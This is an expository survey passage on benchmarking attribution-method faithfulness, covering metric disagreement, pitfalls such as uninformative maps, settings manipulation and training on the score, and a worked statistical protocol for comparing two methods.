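Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, keep the metrics as they are and change the model's training. They added masked images to the training data, so that the masks would be less unfamiliar, and in some versions also images with small adversarial changes. They also tried replacing the usual loss function with the focal loss,

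−(1 − p)^γ log p,

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The first factor reduces the influence of images that the network already classifies confidently, which makes it less prone to overconfidence.

The tests covered ResNet-50 networks, 12 attribution methods, eight metrics and five datasets. Masked images and the focal loss together raised alpha by 0.067 on average, and adding adversarial images increased the gain to 0.083. Adversarial images alone lowered alpha slightly.

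The results behind these averages vary widely. With masked images and the focal loss, alpha on a dataset of car photographs rose from 0.071 to 0.360 for a metric that hides the important regions of the image and records the drop in confidence. It fell from 0.606 to 0.496 for a metric that keeps the important regions and hides the rest.

More consistent rankings can save computation. Gomez and Mouchère calculated the share of their test images needed to identify the same winning method with 95% probability. The share fell from 47.3% to 28.5% for four methods related to Grad-CAM, but rose from 70.0% to 75.6% for four methods based on masking.

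The approach has two drawbacks. Results from specially trained networks may not apply to ordinarily trained ones. Also, the training masks came from averages of the network's last feature maps, and Grad-CAM and its relatives use weighted averages of the same maps, so the training masks may resemble the masks these methods produce more than those of other methods. F-Fidelity avoids this risk by using random masks.

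#### A benchmark on documents

In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on four models that process documents using text, layout and images. Their benchmark covers three tasks, eight datasets and 17 metrics. To choose fill values, they masked a random 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of the words and image patches and measured how well the models still performed.

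They found moderate to strong agreement among several faithfulness metrics, which is more encouraging than the earlier studies' results. Versions of MuFidelity that masked 20%, 40% and 60% of the features also agreed strongly with each other. Changing the subset size therefore does not always reverse a ranking the way it does in the four-feature model.

Metrics can also agree because they share a procedure. Occlusion ranked as the most faithful method overall, but most of the faithfulness metrics also mask features and record the score, so they may favour a method that works the same way.

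Saifullah and colleagues call infidelity and Monotonicity unreliable. This may be unjustified for infidelity, because they used a version that replaces the entire input with noise, which mainly tests whether the attributions add up to the total change in the score. A metric can measure that accurately and still disagree with metrics that test how the total is divided among the features.

### Noisy measurements or different claims

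The case of infidelity raises the question of how to interpret disagreement in general. One view is that all the metrics are imperfect measurements of a single quantity, faithfulness, like several cheap thermometers in the same room. Better metrics should then agree more closely. Shanklin and colleagues argue instead that the metrics test different claims that an attribution might make, and they sort these claims into three families:

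- **Correspondence:** the attributions predict or track changes in the score. MuFidelity and infidelity test this.
- **Dependence:** changing the important features changes the score. Deletion and comprehensiveness test this.
- **Retained support:** the important features are enough to keep the score high, or changing the others makes little difference. Insertion and sufficiency test this.

They call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for some prediction, the metrics rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. To show that this can happen between all three families, they built a model with four features and a full score of 20. Masking the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. In this example, sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two features with the highest attributions.

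| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric prefers a different attribution. All the scores are exact, so sampling noise plays no part.

The broader argument runs as follows:

1. Faithfulness is a form of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate.
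2. An attribution vector does not determine its own claim. One can read it as a set of predictions, a ranking or a selection of important features.
3. The demand for a faithful explanation is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the claim, the inputs on which to test it, and how to combine the results.
4. Existing metrics all compare the explanation with the model's scores, but they make these choices differently.
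5. If the metrics were noisy measurements of one quantity, they would share a target and differ only in their errors. Instead, their formulas define different targets.
6. Most of the important disagreement therefore comes from different specifications, and a user should choose between them according to what the explanation is for.

The second premise is convincing for a bare vector of numbers, but less so for some attribution methods. Attribution B in the four-feature model is defined as the drops from masking each feature alone. Someone who presents it that way is making a definite claim, and masking two features together does not test that claim.

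The fifth premise is the weakest, because metrics with different formulas could still measure the same property. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics in a common form, recover each metric's ranking exactly, and take this as evidence that the metrics define different quantities. But one could describe a mercury thermometer as an exact measurement of the volume of mercury and an electronic one as an exact measurement of resistance, yet both are useful for measuring temperature.

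The stronger evidence comes from models that people understand completely. In the four-feature model, A has the best deletion score and C has the best insertion score. The example involves no fill value or sampling that could explain this disagreement, and neither score gets any fact about the model wrong.

### What more samples would settle

If disagreement were mostly random error, more data should make it disappear. Some of it would disappear and some would not:

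| Source of disagreement | Effect of more samples |
|---|---|
| Random subsets or random fill values | Disappears with more runs per image |
| Differences between images | The average ranking settles, but alpha stays about the same |
| A fill that damages the input or leaves information behind | Remains |
| Different subset sizes | Remains |
| Removing important features in one test and keeping them in another | Remains |

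Random error also weakens the correlation between metrics. If 80% of the variance in one metric's scores is noise, its correlation with a perfectly precise measurement of the same quantity can be at most √0.2, or about 0.45. For sensitivity, the correlation between the single-pixel test and deletion is 0.34, so their underlying agreement could be much closer. The correlation of 0.00 for DeepSHAP is harder to explain by noise, which shrinks a real correlation without removing it.

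Metrics can still disagree after more sampling, either because they test different claims or because a measurement is faulty. If a black fill ruins every prediction, for example, more samples will not fix the measurement. The reversal on CIFAR-10 seems to have both kinds of cause. It arose partly because finding pixels that matter is different from finding pixels the network can do without, and partly because the mean fill left edges visible and probabilities cannot exceed 1. None of these studies measures how much each cause contributes.

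Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that changing the fill can change what is being measured, but doesn't always. In the earlier income example, filling in zero measures something different from filling in the mean, while masking a photograph in black usually measures the same thing as masking it in grey.

Two tests that use retraining also measure different things. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues point out that removing the top-ranked features, as ROAR does, tests whether an attribution identified all the useful information, while keeping only those features tests whether it identified information that the model uses.

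The difference matters because features with negative attributions rank last, so ROAR leaves them in the image, and they often cover part of the object. Cai and colleagues kept only 10% of the features in each image and retrained. Accuracy was over 20% higher with the top-ranked features than with the bottom-ranked ones, so the ranking contained useful information. When they instead removed the features with the largest absolute attributions, accuracy fell 6% below the result for random removal. ROAR's finding that popular methods are no better than random may therefore be partly due to how it chooses which features to remove.

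The view that all metrics measure one thing is still partly right. On the four-feature model, A, B and C all beat a random ranking on both deletion and insertion, and the two metrics differ only in how they order the three. Metrics can therefore all separate reasonable attributions from random ones and still rank the reasonable ones differently. Even that limited agreement can fail, as when DeepSHAP scored worse than random on CIFAR-10.

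Shanklin and colleagues choose between reasonable attributions based on the setting. The official interpretation of the American rules on loan refusals gives the example of a lender comparing the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. This supports using a barely approved applicant as the fill value, instead of an excellent one. The rules do not specify how to treat factors that work only in combination, so they leave open whether to rank the reasons by Shapley values or by single removals.

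## Pitfalls in comparing attribution methods, and how to avoid them

An attribution method can score highest in a faithfulness comparison for reasons largely unrelated to how well it describes the model. The six pitfalls below are the best documented, and a careful protocol can avoid most of them.

### Methods that work like the metric

HiPe is an attribution method that masks large overlapping squares of an image, finds the ones that lower the score most, and repeats this with smaller squares inside them. Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021), in *Believe The HiPe*, compared it with eight other methods on ResNet50. On MSCOCO photographs, HiPe had the highest insertion score, 0.68, just ahead of Grad-CAM at 0.67. They write that they "would expect this to be the case", because HiPe perturbs the input directly, much as the insertion and deletion tests do.

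The other results suggest that this resemblance gives only a limited advantage. HiPe came only seventh of nine on deletion for the same collection, and RISE and Extremal Perturbation, which also mask the input, came fifth and sixth on insertion. HiPe's fill may partly explain its uneven results, because it replaces each square with the square's average colour, which is closer to the insertion test's blurred canvas than to the deletion test's zero fill.

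Masking methods don't always score higher on other networks either. Møller and colleagues subtracted deletion scores from insertion scores and found that RISE scored 0.532 and Integrated Gradients 0.313 on VGG16, a convolutional network. On a vision transformer, RISE scored 0.336 and Integrated Gradients 0.456. Masking methods are only guaranteed an advantage when the method and the metric perform the same calculation, as when an experimenter uses MuFidelity with k = 1 to test a method that masks one unit at a time.

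Attribution methods that measure how masking changes the score have an advantage on masking tests. They are a good choice for someone who wants to know the effect of masking, but winning such a test is weak evidence that they would do well on a different kind of test. An experimenter can reduce the advantage by using a fill, unit and subset size that none of the methods uses internally.

### Coarse and fine heatmaps

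Gevaert and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did well on some metrics, while DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and another fine-grained method did well on others. They suggest that the difference in granularity could be the cause. Grad-CAM typically divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 7 by 7 grid, so each of its values covers 1,024 pixels. KernelSHAP assigns values to whole image segments, while DeepSHAP gives every pixel its own value.

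Deleting large units does not always favour coarse maps. On ImageNet, segment deletion was one of the few metrics on which Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse, clearly lost to DeepSHAP. Gevaert and colleagues had expected pixel deletion to favour methods that find a few damaging pixels, and segment deletion to favour methods that find the right regions.

One likely reason is that their segments, about 100 per image and roughly 500 pixels each, were smaller than Grad-CAM's cells. Averaging DeepSHAP's values over a segment also removes much of the pixel-level noise. Large units can therefore help a fine-grained method, and it is hard to predict which method will benefit from a given unit.

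Changing a method's resolution can also improve one score while worsening another. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) introduced HSIC-Attribution, which masks random cells of a grid and measures how strongly the output depends on each cell. Changing the grid size worsened its insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340 but improved its deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090. The paper argues that deletion favours sharp maps, whereas RISE's more spread-out maps do well on insertion. It recommends deletion, the metric on which HSIC-Attribution beats its rivals, as the better test.

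An experimenter should test at several unit sizes, including one smaller than the coarsest method's cells. If the best-scoring method changes with unit size, the experimenter should report both results.

### High scores for uninformative maps

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, built a useless heatmap to expose a flaw in two popular metrics. Both metrics multiply the image by a heatmap with values from 0 to 1, so that highlighted areas stay visible and the rest goes dark. If y is the class probability for the full image and o is the probability for the multiplied image, then

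Average Drop = 100 × max(0, y − o)/y,

averaged over images, and Average Increase is the percentage of images for which o is greater than y. A small drop and a frequent increase are supposed to show that the heatmap kept what matters.

Their map, Fake-CAM, is 1 everywhere except for a single 0 in the top-left corner. Multiplying a photograph by it blackens only that corner pixel, so the probability hardly drops, and for nearly half of the images it rises slightly. A map of all ones would never raise the probability, because it would leave the photograph unchanged.

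These are the results for ResNet-50 on all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, as percentages:

| Map | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.38 | 47.54 | 38.06 | 38.72 |
| Grad-CAM | 32.99 | 24.27 | 17.49 | 48.48 |
| Score-CAM | 8.61 | 46.00 | 13.33 | 54.16 |

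Deletion and insertion both expose Fake-CAM here, but insertion alone is less reliable. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM's insertion score of 35.70 beat three of the five real methods, including Grad-CAM at 19.56. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score corrects this, giving Fake-CAM 2.8 and Grad-CAM 8.4.

MuFidelity can give a nearly uniform map a slightly positive score. For example, a map on a grid of 81 cells might assign an attribution of 0 to one corner cell and 1 to all the others. If the corner's true effect is half a standard deviation below the average cell's, the map's correlation with the best possible attribution is 0.5/√80, or 0.056. Its MuFidelity is this correlation multiplied by the highest score that any attribution can reach. That score is poor, but Kasmi and colleagues found real methods that scored below zero.

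Poppi and colleagues propose a combined score, ADCC, which is the harmonic mean of three quantities:

- one minus the Average Drop, as a fraction
- one minus the map's complexity, which is roughly the share of the image that it highlights
- coherency, which measures how little the map changes when the method runs again on the multiplied image

A harmonic mean is low whenever any of its parts is low. Fake-CAM highlights nearly everything, so its ADCC is almost zero.

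Domeniconi and colleagues then built a map, HalfCAM, that scores well on ADCC without showing which pixels matter. It is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Its complexity is therefore about 0.5, and the network can still recognise the image after the map dims it. With perfect coherency and no drop in probability, its ADCC would be 3/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75, about the same as Grad-CAM's 0.753 on ResNet-50. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, HalfCAM's scores were comparable to those of real methods.

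Domeniconi and colleagues propose ARCC, a mean score in which ROAD replaces the Average Drop. ROAD is the gap between the results of removing the least relevant pixels first and removing the most relevant first. An uninformative ranking has a gap near zero, which lowers the mean. HalfCAM scores low on ARCC, but it also scores low on ROAD alone.

The other two parts of ARCC do not measure faithfulness. If a model relies on the whole picture, a faithful map is broad, and ARCC penalises it. Domeniconi and colleagues found that ARCC agreed best with the correct answers on their artificial images, but the relevant shapes in those images are often very small, so the experiment doesn't address this objection.

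### Choosing settings that produce a winner

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, treat the choice of settings as an attack on the evaluation. An experimenter who wants a certain result searches the settings that other papers commonly use and reports only the most convenient ones. They study two strategies:

- **Intra-manipulation** looks for the settings that give one method its best score.
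- **Inter-manipulation** looks for the settings that maximise the chosen method's score minus the sum of its rivals' scores.

They applied both to deletion scores for three methods: layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), Saliency and KernelSHAP. They allowed three step sizes, three fills (Gaussian noise, uniform noise and blur), and attributions with or without normalisation, which gives 18 combinations. Normalisation that preserves the order of the features should not affect a deletion score, so differences between the combinations come mostly from the step size and the fill.

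On MNIST digits, changing the fill from uniform noise to blur was enough to move LRP from last place to first. Its score went from 25.19 to 19.31, while Saliency's went from 20.23 to 22.96. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays, inter-manipulation could make any of the three methods the winner:

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method (the usual settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
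| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Lower scores are better, but only scores within the same row are comparable. Some of the best scores lead by small margins, and the paper doesn't test whether those margins exceed the noise.

The attack often failed on other data. Across the four datasets, it succeeded in three of eight attempts to promote a method that was not already in first place. On ImageNet, Saliency ranked first under every reported choice of settings. The search does not target rank, so with two rivals it counts a setting as an improvement even if all three methods look worse by the same amount. An experimenter who targeted rank directly might succeed more often.

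The intra-manipulation results look more dramatic than they are. LRP's score on ImageNet fell from 129.61 to 41.48, but these scores seem to be areas not divided by the number of steps. Doubling the step size halves the number of steps, which roughly halves the area for any ranking. The usual deletion score, which runs from 0 to 1, would remove this effect.

As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank. They rank the methods under every combination of settings, starting from 0 for the best, then divide each rank by the number of methods and take the average. With three methods, the score lies between 0 and 2/3. Over all four datasets, LRP scored 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and Saliency 0.41.

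Averaging over settings makes it harder to hide an unfavourable one. On ImageNet, Saliency had the worst Mean Resilience Rank even though it came first under the usual settings. But someone still has to choose the settings, and Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a bad choice could make manipulation easier. Averaging ranks also discards the size of each difference, and the result depends on which methods are compared. In MuFidelity, averaging over subset sizes would mix scores that reward different attributions.

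Manipulation needn't be deliberate. A researcher who adjusts the settings until the results look sensible may pick a winner in the same way.

### Training a method on the score

Møller and colleagues' theory of the insertion curve, covered earlier, led to a method called Ra-NEM, which learns to produce rankings with good insertion and deletion scores. It attaches a second network to the model being explained. The second network reads the model's internal representations and outputs a heatmap, while the original model stays fixed. Training works as follows:

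1. Take an image and compute its heatmap.
2. Pick six values of k at random, spread over the range from one pixel to the whole image.
3. For each k, add random noise to the heatmap and keep the k highest pixels. Replace the others with zeros, blur or noise.
4. Run the original model on the result, and adjust the second network to raise the probability of the original class.

Selecting the top k pixels is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient, so the training algorithm uses the gradient of a smooth approximation instead.

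Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 ImageNet images and tested it on 1,000 others. These are insertion scores minus deletion scores:

| Network | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | RISE, 0.568 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | NEMt, 0.440 |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | Integrated Gradients, 0.456 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | RISE, 0.532 |

NEMt is an earlier method of the same type. Ra-NEM came first on three networks but fifth on VGG16, so training on the score does not guarantee first place. On ResNet50 and the vision transformer, its lead over the runner-up was not statistically significant by the paper's threshold. Ra-NEM took about 0.004 seconds per image, compared with almost 13 seconds for RISE.

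#### Checks on other metrics and fills

Møller and colleagues ran four further checks, which vary in how independent they are of the training:

- **Changing the prediction.** On ResNet50, masking 16.8% of the pixels in Ra-NEM's order changed the predicted class, compared with 24.2% for RISE and 31.3% for Integrated Gradients. This is a different summary of almost the same experiment, with a zero fill that Ra-NEM had seen in training.
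- **Noise in the input.** Ra-NEM's heatmaps changed less than those of the other methods when the image changed slightly. This measures stability, and a map can be stable without being faithful.
- **A randomised model.** When the model's weights were random, the heatmaps had a rank correlation of only 0.051 with the originals. The result rules out a heatmap that ignores the model. But Ra-NEM reads the model's internal representations, so scrambling them was always likely to change its output.
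- **Other fills.** On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM beat RISE and Integrated Gradients with noise, zeros and blur. It had trained on all three.

A separate experiment on training fills is more informative. The standard test uses zeros for deletion and blur for insertion. Ra-NEM scored 0.465 on it when trained only with noise and 0.468 when trained with all three fills, so what it learned from noise carried over to fills it had not seen in training.

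The same checks also show that the fill can change the ranking of the other methods. RISE beat Integrated Gradients on ConvNeXt whenever insertion and deletion used the same fill, but lost by 0.253 to 0.332 on the standard test.

Møller and colleagues did not test MuFidelity because it assumes a linear relationship between attributions and score changes, and Ra-NEM's values only rank the pixels.

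#### A principled method or a spoiled test

Møller and colleagues call direct optimisation a "principled way of generating high-quality attributions", provided that these curves capture a property worth having. If someone wants the ranking that keeps the model's prediction intact with the fewest pixels, it makes sense to search for that ranking directly rather than rely on a heuristic. Ra-NEM also did well on images it had not trained on, so it did not simply memorise good masks.

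The opposing view is that a score stops being independent evidence once a method trains on it. A ranking can raise the insertion score either because it identifies what the model uses on the intact image or because it exploits the model's reaction to half-empty images, and the score alone doesn't show which. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), which optimises the insertion curve directly, similarly argues that a high score shows only that the retained pixels are enough to produce the prediction along that sequence of masked images. The network may compute the prediction differently on the original image.

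Ra-NEM's result is good evidence that the training worked and that the ranking is useful for this kind of masking, but weak evidence that Ra-NEM is more faithful than RISE or Integrated Gradients in any broader sense. Tests with masked attention in transformers, or on artificial images with a known relevant region, would be more independent.

*Learn to Rank* (2026) also trains an attribution method on deletion and insertion, using smooth versions of the sorting and selection steps. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (Yoshikawa and Iwata, 2024) fine-tunes the model itself so that explanations from LIME, KernelSHAP or Grad-CAM score better, by adding penalties for poor insertion and deletion scores to the usual prediction error. This can be useful if people will use the fine-tuned model, but the higher scores don't show that explanations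 of the original model were faithful.

### Different amounts of retained information

Deletion, insertion and MuFidelity mask the same number of units for every method. When a metric uses the attribution itself as the mask, the amount masked varies between methods, which is how Fake-CAM keeps nearly the whole image. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a similar problem with language models.

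They examined two metrics called Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Each word has an attribution between 0 and 1, and Soft-NS keeps the word with that probability. Otherwise, it sets the word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word in the model) to zero. The metric then measures how far the model's predictions for the next word move from the original ones:

Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D)/D₀,

where D is the distance after this random masking and D₀ is the distance when every word is zero. A high score means that the retained words preserve the prediction. Soft-NC does the reverse, removing words with high attributions and measuring how much the prediction changes.

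A method with higher attributions on average keeps more words, which makes the prediction easier to preserve. On film reviews with a Llama model, random numbers beat all six established methods in the test. The table shows three of them, along with Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method:

| Attribution | Average number of words kept | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
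| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Huang and Chan's correction raises every attribution to a power α, chosen separately for each method and text so that the average of the new attributions equals a target π. For example, squaring attributions of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 reduces the expected number of retained words from 1.6 to 1.08 without changing the order of the attributions. They repeat the test for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random masks for each value, and compute the area under the curve.

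Huang and Chan tested eight attribution methods and the random attribution on two language models and five datasets. When they controlled the number of words, the random attribution had the lowest average Soft-NS on both models, as it should. No method was clearly best. On Soft-NC, the random attribution still beat three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other. For the most part, the methods beat the random attribution only when π was above 0.5. They leave open whether this is because the models need that much context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

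Grad-ELLM had the best average Soft-NC on both models, by 0.919 to 0.887 on one and 0.520 to 0.517 on the other. The larger lead depends on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. Scores there run from about 1.6 to 2.4, but stay below 0.82 on the other four datasets. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would fall to fourth place on that model. Huang and Chan also acknowledge that they designed Grad-ELLM to produce evenly calibrated attributions, which suit these metrics, so the metrics may favor it.

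The correction equalises the number of words but not the information in them, since removing "not" from a review can matter more than removing several other words. It also cannot raise an attribution of exactly zero, so if half of the words have zero attribution, no positive power can bring the average above 0.5.

### A protocol for comparing two methods

The following protocol uses MuFidelity as its example, but most of it applies to other metrics too:

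1. **Fix the settings before seeing any results.** Choose the unit, subset sizes, number of subsets, fills, model output and correlation coefficient. Name one combination as the main test. Use separate images for any pilot study.
2. **Check for unfair advantages.** Record which methods use similar masks or have trained on the score. If any have, add a test that they have not trained on.
3. **Include a random attribution,** and preferably a nearly uniform map such as Fake-CAM.
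4. **Use the same random subsets for every method** on a given image.
5. **Test the paired differences.** Subtract one method's score from the other's on each image, and test these differences instead of comparing two separate averages.
6. **Report the share of images on which each method wins,** together with the average difference.
7. **Repeat the comparison with other subset sizes and fills,** and publish all the results and settings.

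Gevaert and colleagues' guidelines include several of these steps. They recommend choosing a baseline, such as a random attribution, selecting metrics, comparing every method with the baseline, and then comparing the best methods in pairs. They use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for both comparisons because it does not assume that scores follow a bell curve. They also report the share of images on which each method scores better, which helps a developer decide whether a slower method is worth the extra computing time.

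They suggest selecting metrics by using knowledge of the task or by running a pilot study. In their ImageNet example, they ran all the metrics on 64 images and discarded those with a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.3. When two of the remaining metrics were strongly correlated, they kept only one. This saves computation, but it favours metrics that rank methods consistently, and a consistent metric can still be invalid. The pilot study also lets the experimenter see which methods score best before choosing the metrics.

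The protocol above goes further by fixing the main test in advance and checking whether any method was trained on the score. It also requires testing every method on the same feature subsets, at several subset sizes and with more than one fill for masked features.

#### A worked example

Suppose that a team wants to compare two invented methods, P and Q. It divides each image into 81 cells and chooses its main test in advance: masking 16 cells, about 20% of the image, with the dataset mean, and using 400 subsets per image. Ten images are too few for a real study, but they keep the arithmetic short:

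| Image | P | Q | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| 9 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.220 | 0.171 | 0.049 |

The random attribution averages −0.01. P beats it on nine images and Q on eight, so both methods seem to contain some information.

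If the team treated the two columns as separate samples, the difference of 0.049 would have a standard error of 0.057, and they could not tell the methods apart. Most of that uncertainty comes from images on which both methods score high or both score low. The paired differences vary much less, so their standard error is only 0.013.

For the Wilcoxon test, the team ranks the ten differences by size, ignoring their signs. P does better on eight of the ten images, and the two negative differences are the smallest, so their ranks add up to 3 (1 + 2) out of a total of 55. If neither method were better, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Only 10 of the 1,024 possible sign patterns would then be at least this lopsided in either direction, which gives a p-value of 0.0098.

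The team then repeats the comparison with two other subset sizes and a second fill:

| Share of cells masked | Mean fill | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | P ahead by 0.06, wins 9 of 10 | P ahead by 0.05, wins 8 of 10 |
| 20% | P ahead by 0.05, wins 8 of 10 | P ahead by 0.03, wins 7 of 10 |
| 50% | Q ahead by 0.02, wins 6 of 10 | Q ahead by 0.04, wins 8 of 10 |

Running six tests raises the chance that at least one will look significant by luck. If the team had not named a main test, a simple correction would be to divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, and the p-value of 0.0098 would be just above the new threshold of 0.0083. Because the team chose the main test in advance, it can use the 0.05 threshold for that test and treat the other five results as checks.

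The team can report that P predicts the effects of masking up to a fifth of the image better than Q does, for this model and these fills. It shouldn't call P more faithful in general, because Q predicts better when half of the cells are masked. Q may capture joint effects better, or the larger masks may make the model's predictions unreliable. The team can check how often random masks of that size change the prediction to an unrelated class.

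The full comparison takes 2,400 masked runs per image, from three subset sizes, two fills and 400 subsets, however many methods the team compares.
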